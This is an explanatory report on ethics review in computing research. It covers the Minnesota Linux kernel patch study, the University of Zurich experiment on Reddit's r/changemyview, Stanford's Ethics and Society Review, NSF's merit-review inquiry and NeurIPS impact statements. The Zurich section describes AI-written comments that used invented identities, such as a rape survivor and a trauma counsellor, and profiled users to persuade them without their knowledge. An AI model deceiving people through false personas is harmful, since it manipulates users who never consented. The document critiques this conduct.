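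The programme committee never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it did not have to, because it judged the study by the Menlo Report, the 2012 US ethical guidelines for research on information and communication technology. Under these guidelines, researchers should consider people who could be harmed even if they are not the direct subjects. The committee had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of such people. It also believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as good scientifically, with much less potential for harm.

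This is a more useful way to judge a computing study, because it covers the people the study affects even when the data are about something else. But a conference can only apply it after the work is done. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the Menlo Report without a replacement, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

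### The ban and the withdrawal

The maintainers' anger peaked in April 2021, when another Minnesota developer, working on a different project, posted a buggy patch produced by an experimental tool for finding errors in code. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, posted on Slashdot by destinyland, quotes an LWN report explaining that kernel developers suspected the deception was still going on. They were wrong about this patch, but the earlier experiment had given them reason to be suspicious.

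Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the whole university from contributing and began removing its earlier patches until someone could check them. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later thanked the developers who helped with the checking, and a commenter on LWN counted 85 of them.

Leaders of the computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, the same day they learned its details, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The university's IRB had ruled on the study months earlier, but the people Oakes wanted to put in charge of such work had not known what it involved.

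The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, wrote to the university two days later. TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* reported that the Foundation called experiments on people without their consent unethical and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The Foundation also asked that future IRB reviews "normally ensure the consent of those being experimented on", according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

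In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu, Wu and Pakki (2021) apologised for the extra work. They had not asked the maintainers for permission because they thought the maintainers would then look out for the flawed patches. Kroah-Hartman replied that the university first had to take the steps in the foundation's letter.

The conference's whole programme committee then investigated, with more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members. They found ethical problems, and also decided that the paper's account of the patches was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that its experiments did not convincingly support its main claims. The study had therefore put the maintainers at risk while producing very little knowledge. The chairs were preparing a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper.

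On 9 May the university apologised again in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). It called the project "ill-conceived" and promised to educate its staff and students in research ethics. It also maintained that the patches its researchers had sent before the project were good-faith attempts to fix bugs. Lu received counselling about his mistakes, according to Times Higher Education.

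### What the maintainers would have agreed to

The researchers assumed they had to either deceive the maintainers or give up the experiment. Feitelson tested this assumption by surveying 168 open-source developers and 56 researchers who study software engineering. The developers were largely open to transparent research. Many would accept an experiment if they knew about it and consented, and in special cases if only the project's leaders agreed. A few leaders could therefore have approved the Minnesota study and stopped any bad patch from getting through, while the reviewers remained unaware. However, only about 9% of the developers he contacted replied, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer.

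The Linux kernel community has since added *Researcher Guidelines* to its documentation. The guidelines welcome research on code and public messages, but require researchers to get explicit agreement from any developer whose behaviour they want to study through active experiments. They explain that developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not intentionally flawed ones.

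At least one later project followed these rules. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes a tool that looks for a type of error in the kernel. Its developers sent fixes for 32 problems to the maintainers and reported whether the maintainers accepted them. Before emailing the maintainers, the developers obtained a waiver from their faculty's ethics committee on the grounds that they would not deceive anyone.

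### AI accounts on a Reddit forum

The second study was clearly about people rather than code. Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments there. They told neither the users nor the volunteer moderators, even though the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content.

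The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum on 26 April 2025. A draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, described three experimental conditions and reported how often the comments won a delta.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | About 17% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | About 18% |
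| Community-aligned | Training on earlier comments that had won deltas | About 9% |

For the personalised comments, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their Reddit history. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The AI accounts also used invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Someone who had written about abuse might have taken comfort or advice from an invented survivor. The researchers said they read every comment to check for harm before posting it, which means a person approved these identities.

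### Reasons to doubt the persuasive effect

The draft claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, which won a delta only about 3% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the human figure includes people who wrote a quick reply without much hope of changing anyone's mind. A delta is also a public gesture, so it does not measure belief or show whether the poster still held the new opinion a week later. Some of the posters may have been bots or trolls.

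The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. A comment may have won its delta because the argument was good, or because the poster believed the commenter had lived through the events described. A human willing to lie might have done just as well. The experiment had no condition that could separate these explanations.

The personalised comments did barely better than the generic ones, so profiling users, which they had not expected, added little to the result. Other researchers could not settle any of these doubts, because the team never published the finished study or put it through peer review.

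### What the Zurich committee could do

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had assessed the project in April 2024. It told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform participants during the experiment, and they broke the forum's rules.

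The Zurich researchers were entitled to disregard the ethics committee. The university explained afterwards that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects. Swiss law requires binding approval for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body, but this requirement does not cover a study of political argument. An American IRB, by contrast, can refuse a study within its remit.

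According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised and fine-tuned ones after the review, without consulting the committee again. The profiling of individual users, the most intrusive part of the study, may therefore have had no ethics review.

When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but did not at first try to block the paper. It told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the complaint became public, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. The university said that its committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online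 communities before researchers experimented on them.

### The researchers' defence and the replies

The researchers argued that the danger they were studying was real. Anyone can use a language model to write persuasive comments, and a government or a fraudster would not ask a forum for permission. They thought platforms needed evidence from realistic conditions to prepare for this, and that users who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. They believed the value of this evidence outweighed the small imposition of a controlled study with harmless comments. They also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote the comments, which a laboratory study can't easily establish.

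The moderators replied that people come to the forum to argue with other people and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same forum without posting any AI comments there. The models wrote replies in a closed setting, and human testers compared these with real users' replies.

The researchers' argument would also justify almost any harmful act, since almost any such act can teach something about how to prevent it. Criminals act without permission, but that does not excuse a university for doing the same. Minnesota's researchers had defended their flawed patches similarly, arguing that real attackers would not warn the maintainers either. Security researchers do test defences by attacking them, but normally with the agreement of somebody who has authority over the system.

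### Whether the study needed deception

Studies with consenting participants had already answered much of the question. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or an AI model online. When the model had basic personal information that its opponent had provided, it was more persuasive than humans were. A preprint appeared in March 2024, before the Zurich experiment began.

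Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, went further in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Debaters and canvassers are a tougher comparison than the average Reddit comment. The donations also weaken part of the case for field experiments, because they show that AI can change what people do with their money as well as what they tell a researcher.

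Asking for consent does make a study less realistic. About three quarters of the people who debated the AI in the study by Salvi and colleagues correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI, and people who agree to join an experiment may pay more attention than someone scrolling through a forum. A study of this type cannot fully show how persuasive hidden AI accounts would be to users who aren't expecting them. The Zurich researchers had a point about realism, but it applies only to that question, which is much narrower than whether AI can persuade people.

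The researchers could have studied even that question without experimenting on people who had not consented. With the moderators' agreement, they could have recruited users who accepted that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, and told them afterwards which ones. In any version of the study, they could have left out the false survivors and counsellors. The study might have been a little less realistic, but other researchers could have read and checked the results.

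### Two failures with different remedies

The Minnesota board could already refuse studies within its remit, but it decided that this one was outside it, so more power would not have helped. The maintainers needed someone to apply a different test of scope before August 2020, based on whom the experiment would affect. Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude from the case that an IRB determination alone may not be enough to settle whether security research is ethical. Review within the department, which Oakes suggests, could fill the gap, since computer scientists understand what a patch can do. But the reviewers would be judging their own colleagues, and Minnesota's department did not know the details of the study until the maintainers had banned the university.

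A wider remit would have made no difference in Zurich, where the committee had reviewed the plan and identified both main problems. If the researchers had followed its advice on either informing users or obeying the forum's rules, they could not have run the experiment as they did. The committee needed the power to enforce its advice, and a rule requiring researchers to return for review when they changed the design.

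A general veto would worry many academics, who already complain that committees delay harmless research. The university could let researchers appeal and limit the veto to studies that deceive people or break the rules of the community they take place in, which would exempt most computing projects.

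## Stanford: ethics review as a condition of funding

The Zurich researchers could ignore their ethics committee because nothing they needed depended on its approval. Stanford University, by contrast, has since 2020 required applicants for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before they receive any funds. A panel of academics asks how the research could harm society once other people use it, and what the applicants will do about that.

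In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea for the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a failed grant application. He recalls her remarking that institutional review boards (IRBs) focus on risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Bernstein and Satz set up the ESR with Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and David Magnus, a bioethicist. Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without IRB review, but AI researchers often needed funding, so the ESR made ethics review a condition of receiving it.

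### From statement to funding

Applicants send HAI a one-page statement with their proposal. *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, Stanford's instructions for applicants, suggests that they do three things for each risk:

- describe what could go wrong after the research leaves the laboratory;
- state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce the risk;
- commit to a feature of their own design that puts the principle into practice.

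For example, an employer might use a new sensor to spy on staff. The applicants could adopt the principle that people should control data about themselves, and commit to a design that keeps all data on the user's device.

HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The first panel drew on nine departments, from computer science and medicine to anthropology and history. Panelists write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5. All applicants receive the comments, but not the scores or the panelists' names. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply.

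These applicants answer in writing, and their answers and any new commitments become addenda to the original statement. One of the ESR's chairs handles the exchange and can arrange a meeting if email isn't settling the matter. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel then makes its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the applicants cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

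| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| What it considers | Risks to participants during the study | Risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries after the study |
| When it acts | Before researchers collect data from participants | After HAI's merit review and before HAI releases the money |
| What it can refuse | The study itself, and university officials cannot approve it instead | Only its recommendation for one grant, and HAI can still fund the project |

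The ESR applies to every proposal HAI wants to fund, including those with no human subjects. But it doesn't cover researchers who get their money elsewhere. For example, a doctoral student could download an open-weight model and train it to break into computers without ever applying to HAI.

### A proposal for AI tutors

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the panel dealt with a proposal for AI tutors. Six academics from computer science, education and psychology wanted to build the tutors and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they promised that the tools would help teachers do more and would teach fully autonomously only where no human teacher was available.

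The panel asked what in the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them, and whether the data would include students from different backgrounds. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might learn to concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep. Students likely to drop out, who are often from poorer families, would then get less help.

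In reply, the researchers committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room with the student. A team member who specialised in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system worked for diverse groups. They said they already had a research goal of preventing the system from neglecting students at risk of dropping out, and they promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers.

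The commitment about teachers is the clearest change because it affects what the team would build, though a school that later used the system could still leave students alone with it. The promise to consult experts is weaker, since the researchers could keep it without changing anything.

### The first-year evaluation

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%), and three of those ten had to reply more than once. It eventually recommended all 41, and HAI approved them for funding, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021).

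Bernstein and colleagues also classified the risks that came up in the 35 seed proposals. They credited the panel with raising a risk only if the researchers had not already named it.

| Risk | Proposals where researchers named it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Problems that an IRB should handle | 14 | 6 |
| Too little involvement of the people affected | 13 | 8 |
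| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panelists identified at least one new risk for 26 of the 35 projects. They raised misuse for eight of the 25 projects whose researchers had not mentioned it. But they offered specific ways to reduce a risk only six times. Several researchers complained that the process didn't help them decide how serious a problem was or what to do about it.

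The lead researchers of the 35 seed projects received a survey afterwards, and people from 23 projects answered. Of the 26 respondents, 15 (58%) agreed at least somewhat that the ESR had influenced their project's design. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Four of the six respondents who had to reply to the panel agreed, as did 11 of the other 20, so much of the effect may come from writing the statement and reading the comments. All the respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, though about eight would do so only if HAI required it.

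The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project. Six were too early in their projects to name one but expected the review to shape their work, and five said it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel.

All of this is self-reported, and nobody had asked the researchers about their attitudes or habits before the review. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. The respondents may also have hoped for another HAI grant. The people who designed the programme evaluated it themselves, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews and kept one designer, who was a dean, from seeing the data. Stanford is also a wealthy university that can find a philosopher, a sociologist and a doctor to read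 a computer science proposal.

The survey is decent evidence that the ESR makes researchers think about their designs, but the evaluation did not measure whether the ESR prevented any harm. That would be very difficult to measure, because most of the projects might have been harmless anyway and any damage could take years to appear.

### What five years taught

The organisers told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers seeking more than $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

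The organisers had learned to ask about the setting in which people would use a technology. When one group wanted to build a tool for diagnosing certain cancers, the discussion turned to whether the model might reproduce existing racial and economic gaps in cancer treatment. It also covered whether insurers might use the tool to deny claims, a risk that a review of the algorithm alone could easily have missed.

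They also found that applicants needed a good template, because many had no training in ethics. One group, which planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, realised from examples in the ESR's instructions that its work could be misused. It did so before receiving any money, whereas the drug-discovery company considered misuse only after a conference invitation.

The researchers first promised to publicise the intended uses of their tool and to monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the ESR for more help. In response, the organisers began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is only one case, but it suggests that a question on a grant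 form can make researchers consider misuse early.

The main practical problem is the reviewers' time. Each proposal had two readers, so the 41 proposals of the first year needed at least 82 readings, or five to six for each of about 15 panelists. That is manageable, but Magnus said in 2021 that it would be "quite another" thing to review 400 or 4,000 proposals. Bernstein and colleagues thought triage by staff, postdocs or graduate students could halve the number of proposals that faculty had to read. The 2024 submission acknowledges that such reviews take more time and expertise but gives no figure for hours.

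The ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement. Its selection criteria include the ESR's recommendations, novelty and intellectual merit. In the first-year interviews, an engineer had worried that funding decisions would become a weighted score of scientific merit and benefit to society.

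### Writing what the panel wants

Researchers could learn to satisfy the panel without changing how they work. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that AI researchers already tend to treat the impact statements that conferences require as a formality. Applicants for funding have even more reason to write a reassuring statement.

Some early applicants to the ESR named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The organisers then required a principle and a design commitment for each risk. This makes it harder for applicants to offer empty reassurance, but they can still copy a commitment. In the first year, a group building a stress sensor for workplaces struggled to explain how it would prevent employers from misusing the technology after the study. It eventually promised to stress the privacy features of its design in all its papers, and the panel accepted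 this. The instructions for later applicants include a very similar promise as an example of how to address misuse.

One interviewee warned that statements could become "template-y", though several others asked for more examples and more specific questions. Another interviewee, who had to reply to the panel twice, said the last round felt like "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the design.

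But people can think seriously about a risk even when their motive is to look good. An engineer said in an interview that their group didn't want the panel to embarrass it by spotting an obvious harm, so the group planned to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology. Few groups would do this without a reason, and the exercise may be worth more than the page they write afterwards.

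A better safeguard would be to check later whether researchers kept their commitments. In 2021 the organisers were arranging for grant holders to give a brief update in their annual reports. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the ESR commitments. If nobody asks about them, applicants can promise what the panel wants without having to follow through.

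### A panel that has refused almost nothing

The panel recommended every proposal in its first year, though at least one member wanted to veto several. Bernstein and colleagues themselves warn that a panel that is too lenient could become "ethicswashing", a show of concern that changes nothing.

The organisers reply that they aim to improve designs, not to refuse projects. Levi told Stanford HAI in 2021 that the ESR raises questions but "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". She expects researchers to have good reasons for their choices and a plan to reduce harms where they can. The organisers also argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers can look for funding elsewhere. They admit that this argument would be weaker if many funders adopted similar reviews.

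A low refusal rate alone does not show that a panel is weak. IRBs rarely reject studies either, partly because researchers revise their plans to get approval. The ESR can also delay a grant, and this was enough to get substantive answers from the tutoring group. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer whose project used sensors to respond to the well-being of people in a building, made larger changes. The panel feared that employers would use the system to monitor staff, which her team had not thoroughly considered. She told Stanford HAI that the team was looking at new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and had expanded its research to ask what people wanted done with their information.

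The panel seems less effective when a project's main danger is misuse by people outside the project. Another group proposed AI models that would analyse satellite images for environmental research. The group acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data to train their own. Panelists pointed out that this was an assumption and that naming a danger does not prevent it, but they approved the project without requiring a reply.

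In the survey, 20 of 26 researchers agreed at least somewhat that the ESR should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Several interviewees wanted the panel to reject proposals only after researchers had refused to engage with its advice, and some engineers feared that rejections would block research into important dangers. According to the 2024 submission, if no feasible safeguard is enough, the ESR discusses this with the researchers and informs the funder. The submission does not report how often this has happened.

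The organisers are right that most reviews are better spent helping researchers than looking for reasons to refuse them. But coaching cannot deal with a project whose researchers have no adequate safeguard and want to go ahead anyway. HAI would have to refuse to fund such a project, and the first-year results don't show whether it would.

### Who has copied it

In 2021 James Landay, then HAI's associate director, expected some version of the model to "become the norm in AI development". Three years later, the organisers' submission to NSF named no other university that had adopted it, although an example would have helped their case. The ESR has had more influence within Stanford. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have asked the panel to review projects outside the grant process, and that students on an AI design course do a mock review.

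Other universities offer related services. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) mentions experts at Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah whom researchers can consult about ethics. Bernstein and colleagues made their review compulsory because researchers who seek advice voluntarily are probably the ones who already care about ethics.

The European Union had a much larger compulsory system in Horizon 2020, its former research programme. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and every proposal considered for funding went through an ethics check, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At the European Research Council, staff generally handled proposals that raised no immediate issues, outside experts screened others, and serious or complex cases could get a fuller assessment. The system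 differed from the ESR, but it shows that a large funder can use triage to review the ethics of many proposals.

Universities abroad may also have less need for a separate panel. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) found that 21 of the 22 countries surveyed require or permit research ethics committees to consider effects on society, and only the United States prohibits it.

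### The National Science Foundation's inquiry

A public funder could spread the practice much faster than Stanford can. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs NSF to build ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its merit review. In August 2024, NSF used its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* to ask the public how it should do this.

NSF applicants already had to describe the "broader impacts" of their work, which in practice meant its benefits to society. The Stanford group proposed that applicants also describe possible harms, and that reviewers judge how well the research team could assess and reduce them. The group suggested adding one or two reviewers with relevant expertise to existing panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate process.

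FASEB, the federation of biology societies, wanted a uniform process outside merit review, because NSF chooses panelists for their knowledge of a scientific field and they may know little about ethics or security. FASEB's proposal is closer to how the ESR itself works, since the ESR panel starts only after HAI has judged the science. It would be harder to staff than Stanford's proposal but would probably produce better reviews.

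NSF does not appear to have turned the inquiry into a requirement for applicants. In December 2025 it reduced the minimum number of outside reviews from three to two and made panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, a bulletin from an association of social science organisations. Having fewer reviewers on each proposal would make it harder to include someone who could assess possible harms.

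The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, then made six recommendations on merit review. None of them would require applicants to discuss harms, according to the summary in COSSA and FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026). One would rename "Broader Impacts" as "Societal Benefits" to make the name clearer. But an impact can be good or bad, so the old name left room for the question about harms that the Stanford group wanted to add.

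NSF has also postponed the new edition of its guide for applicants, where such a requirement would naturally appear. Health Research, Inc. (2026) reports that the agency is waiting for the White House budget office to revise the general rules on federal grants. The delay does not fully explain why NSF has not acted, because it has used a supplement to the existing guide to carry out another section of the same Act, which restricts funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes.

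## Conferences: impact statements and ethics review at publication

A large conference reaches most of the field, while Stanford's ethics panel can question only the researchers who apply for Stanford's money. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals, and a paper at a leading one can help a student find a job or a professor get tenure. Companies want their researchers there too. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that 39% of the 1,898 papers at the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, had at least one industry affiliation. Google alone appeared on 13%. University committees have no say over a company's own research, but a conference can set terms for everyone who wants to present there.

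### The proposal of 2018

In 2018 members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the ACM, proposed a small change to peer review. Their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), complains that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work in papers and grant applications but rarely mention the harms. It compares them to medical researchers who write about a treatment and ignore its side effects. It argues that reviewers should require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

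Authors would have to support what they wrote with earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of what is "reasonable", the group suggested authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. For example, someone who invents a system for hiring online workers by the task would have to discuss very low pay. She could design the system to prevent it, or explain what change in the law would prevent it.

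This test is easy on authors, but it would miss many new dangers, because journalists seldom cover a harm that nobody has yet caused.

Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should publish a finished paper even if the project seemed likely to do more harm than good. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of such projects at the grant proposal stage. They also wanted universities to count a habit of choosing harmful projects against researchers in hiring and promotion, as they do with plagiarism.

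The group argued that authors already speculate about benefits and that many harms are about as predictable, even if nobody can foresee every use of a technology. It also expected some authors to copy the same empty statement from paper to paper, but thought this would still be better than papers that never considered harm.

### The compulsory statement of 2020

NeurIPS took up much of the idea in early 2020. Every submission had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compare the requirement with older forms of review and note that it applied whether or not a study had human subjects. If their work was very theoretical, researchers could write that a statement was not applicable. The statement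 did not count towards the page limit.

The organisers gave little guidance, and some of it was contradictory. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one official page said no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, while the call for papers warned that submissions might be rejected for ethical reasons. Researchers with a worrying result could not tell whether describing it candidly would hurt their chances of acceptance.

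The chairs also recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed a paper if technical reviewers flagged it and its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers met both conditions. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset.

*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account of these decisions. The blogger accepted that the chairs could have had good reasons for the four rejections, for instance if the authors had violated professional ethics. But he saw "a fine line to rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome". The chairs had not explained the individual rejections, so outsiders could not judge whether any paper had been rejected for that reason.

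### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of authors opted out, with a rate of 25% among those working on theory and 2% among those working on applications. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis, and few university groups could afford staff for this.

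The team measured the balance of benefits and harms by counting synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 words similar to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative", along with 1.3 words for strengths and 0.6 for limitations. The team calls this a crude proxy. For example, an author can promise to improve healthcare without using any of the words on the list.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements. Some mentioned only benefits or flatly denied any harm, as in "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described benefits at length and ended with a short caveat. The researchers did not report how many statements followed each pattern, but they counted the subjects that authors raised.

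| Subject | Statements that raised it, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 (30%) |
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21%) |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) |
| Environment | 30 (10%) |
| Jobs and productivity | 19 (6%) |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 18 (6%) |

The counts include benefits as well as harms, so a claim that a method saves energy could count under "environment". The most common subject was efficiency, which authors mostly presented as a technical advantage and did not always connect to anyone outside the field.

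Neither study counted how many authors considered misuse. The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the full set of statements that Ashurst and colleagues collected, so at most 6% of the statements used it, though other authors may have described misuse in different words. Some authors who considered misuse argued that their method only improved on what people could already do. This may be true of each small improvement, but a series of them can still produce a capability that nobody had before.

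In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and just under half spent less than one. Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives, since authors gained nothing from writing a thorough statement and did not have to meet a standard of quality. They also warn against judging the requirement by its first year. Three quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though many could probably have opted out, which suggests at least some authors were willing to try.

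### The checklist that replaced it

In 2021 new programme chairs dropped the compulsory section after one year, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist on responsible research, much of which deals with matters such as reproducibility. One question is whether the authors discussed any potential negative effects on society.

The new question asked only about harm, so authors couldn't answer it with a list of benefits. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page to make up for this, authors could use that page for something else. They could also put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which makes it harder to repeat the studies of 2020 and find out whether authors have improved.

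### Papers that reviewers flagged

From 2021, ethics reviewers also assessed flagged papers that were likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because the chairs wanted the process to educate authors.

| Year | Papers in ethics review | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13, all with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 flagged (2.9% of main-track submissions) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted after changes |
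| 2022 | 474 flagged (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers serious enough for ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 502 flagged (3.8%) | None reported |

The 2023 chairs gave the figure for 2022, but the 2022 chairs counted 500. In 2021 the conference also rejected one paper from its separate datasets track, partly on ethical grounds.

Whether a paper at NeurIPS 2021 got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran the conference and its ethics review, report the figures in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. As part of an experiment on peer review, two committees separately assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about one paper or none, so the committees did slightly better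 than chance.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too, splitting over whether there was an ethical issue in about 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews. In about another 35%, both reviewers saw no issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found work on face generation and surveillance, as well as papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. A search like this works for known problems with standard names but wouldn't find a dangerous method that nobody has described before.

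*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that technical reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern, and that 103 of these had no apparent problem. The dataset track had more serious cases. Of the 81 papers flagged there, 31 had confirmed issues, many involving consent, privacy or data scraped from the web.

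The share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) takes the overall trend as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. That is possible, but the number of dataset submissions had more than doubled, so the field may have attracted different papers. Reviewers also flag papers so inconsistently that the share flagged is a poor measure of change.

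The reviews improved some papers. All eight papers that were conditionally accepted in 2021 got into the conference, and some other authors made significant changes after reading the comments. However, authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews that year.

### The NeurIPS rules in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, and the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers contains the current text. The code rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. On most other subjects, authors should consider the possible effects of their work under the code, for example whether people could use their technology to injure someone or impersonate public figures.

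The code's most relevant passage for dual-use research is about release. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with the "necessary safeguards", such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. Authors should also give others enough information to reproduce their results, for example by sharing code and model weights. The code does not specify which duty comes first when the weights themselves are dangerous.

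A doctoral student who trains an open-weight model to break into computers would have to complete the checklist and would find these passages in the code. Most university committees would give the student less guidance. But a stranger can agree to a code of conduct and then ignore it. NeurIPS also does not require a separate broader impact section explaining the risk.

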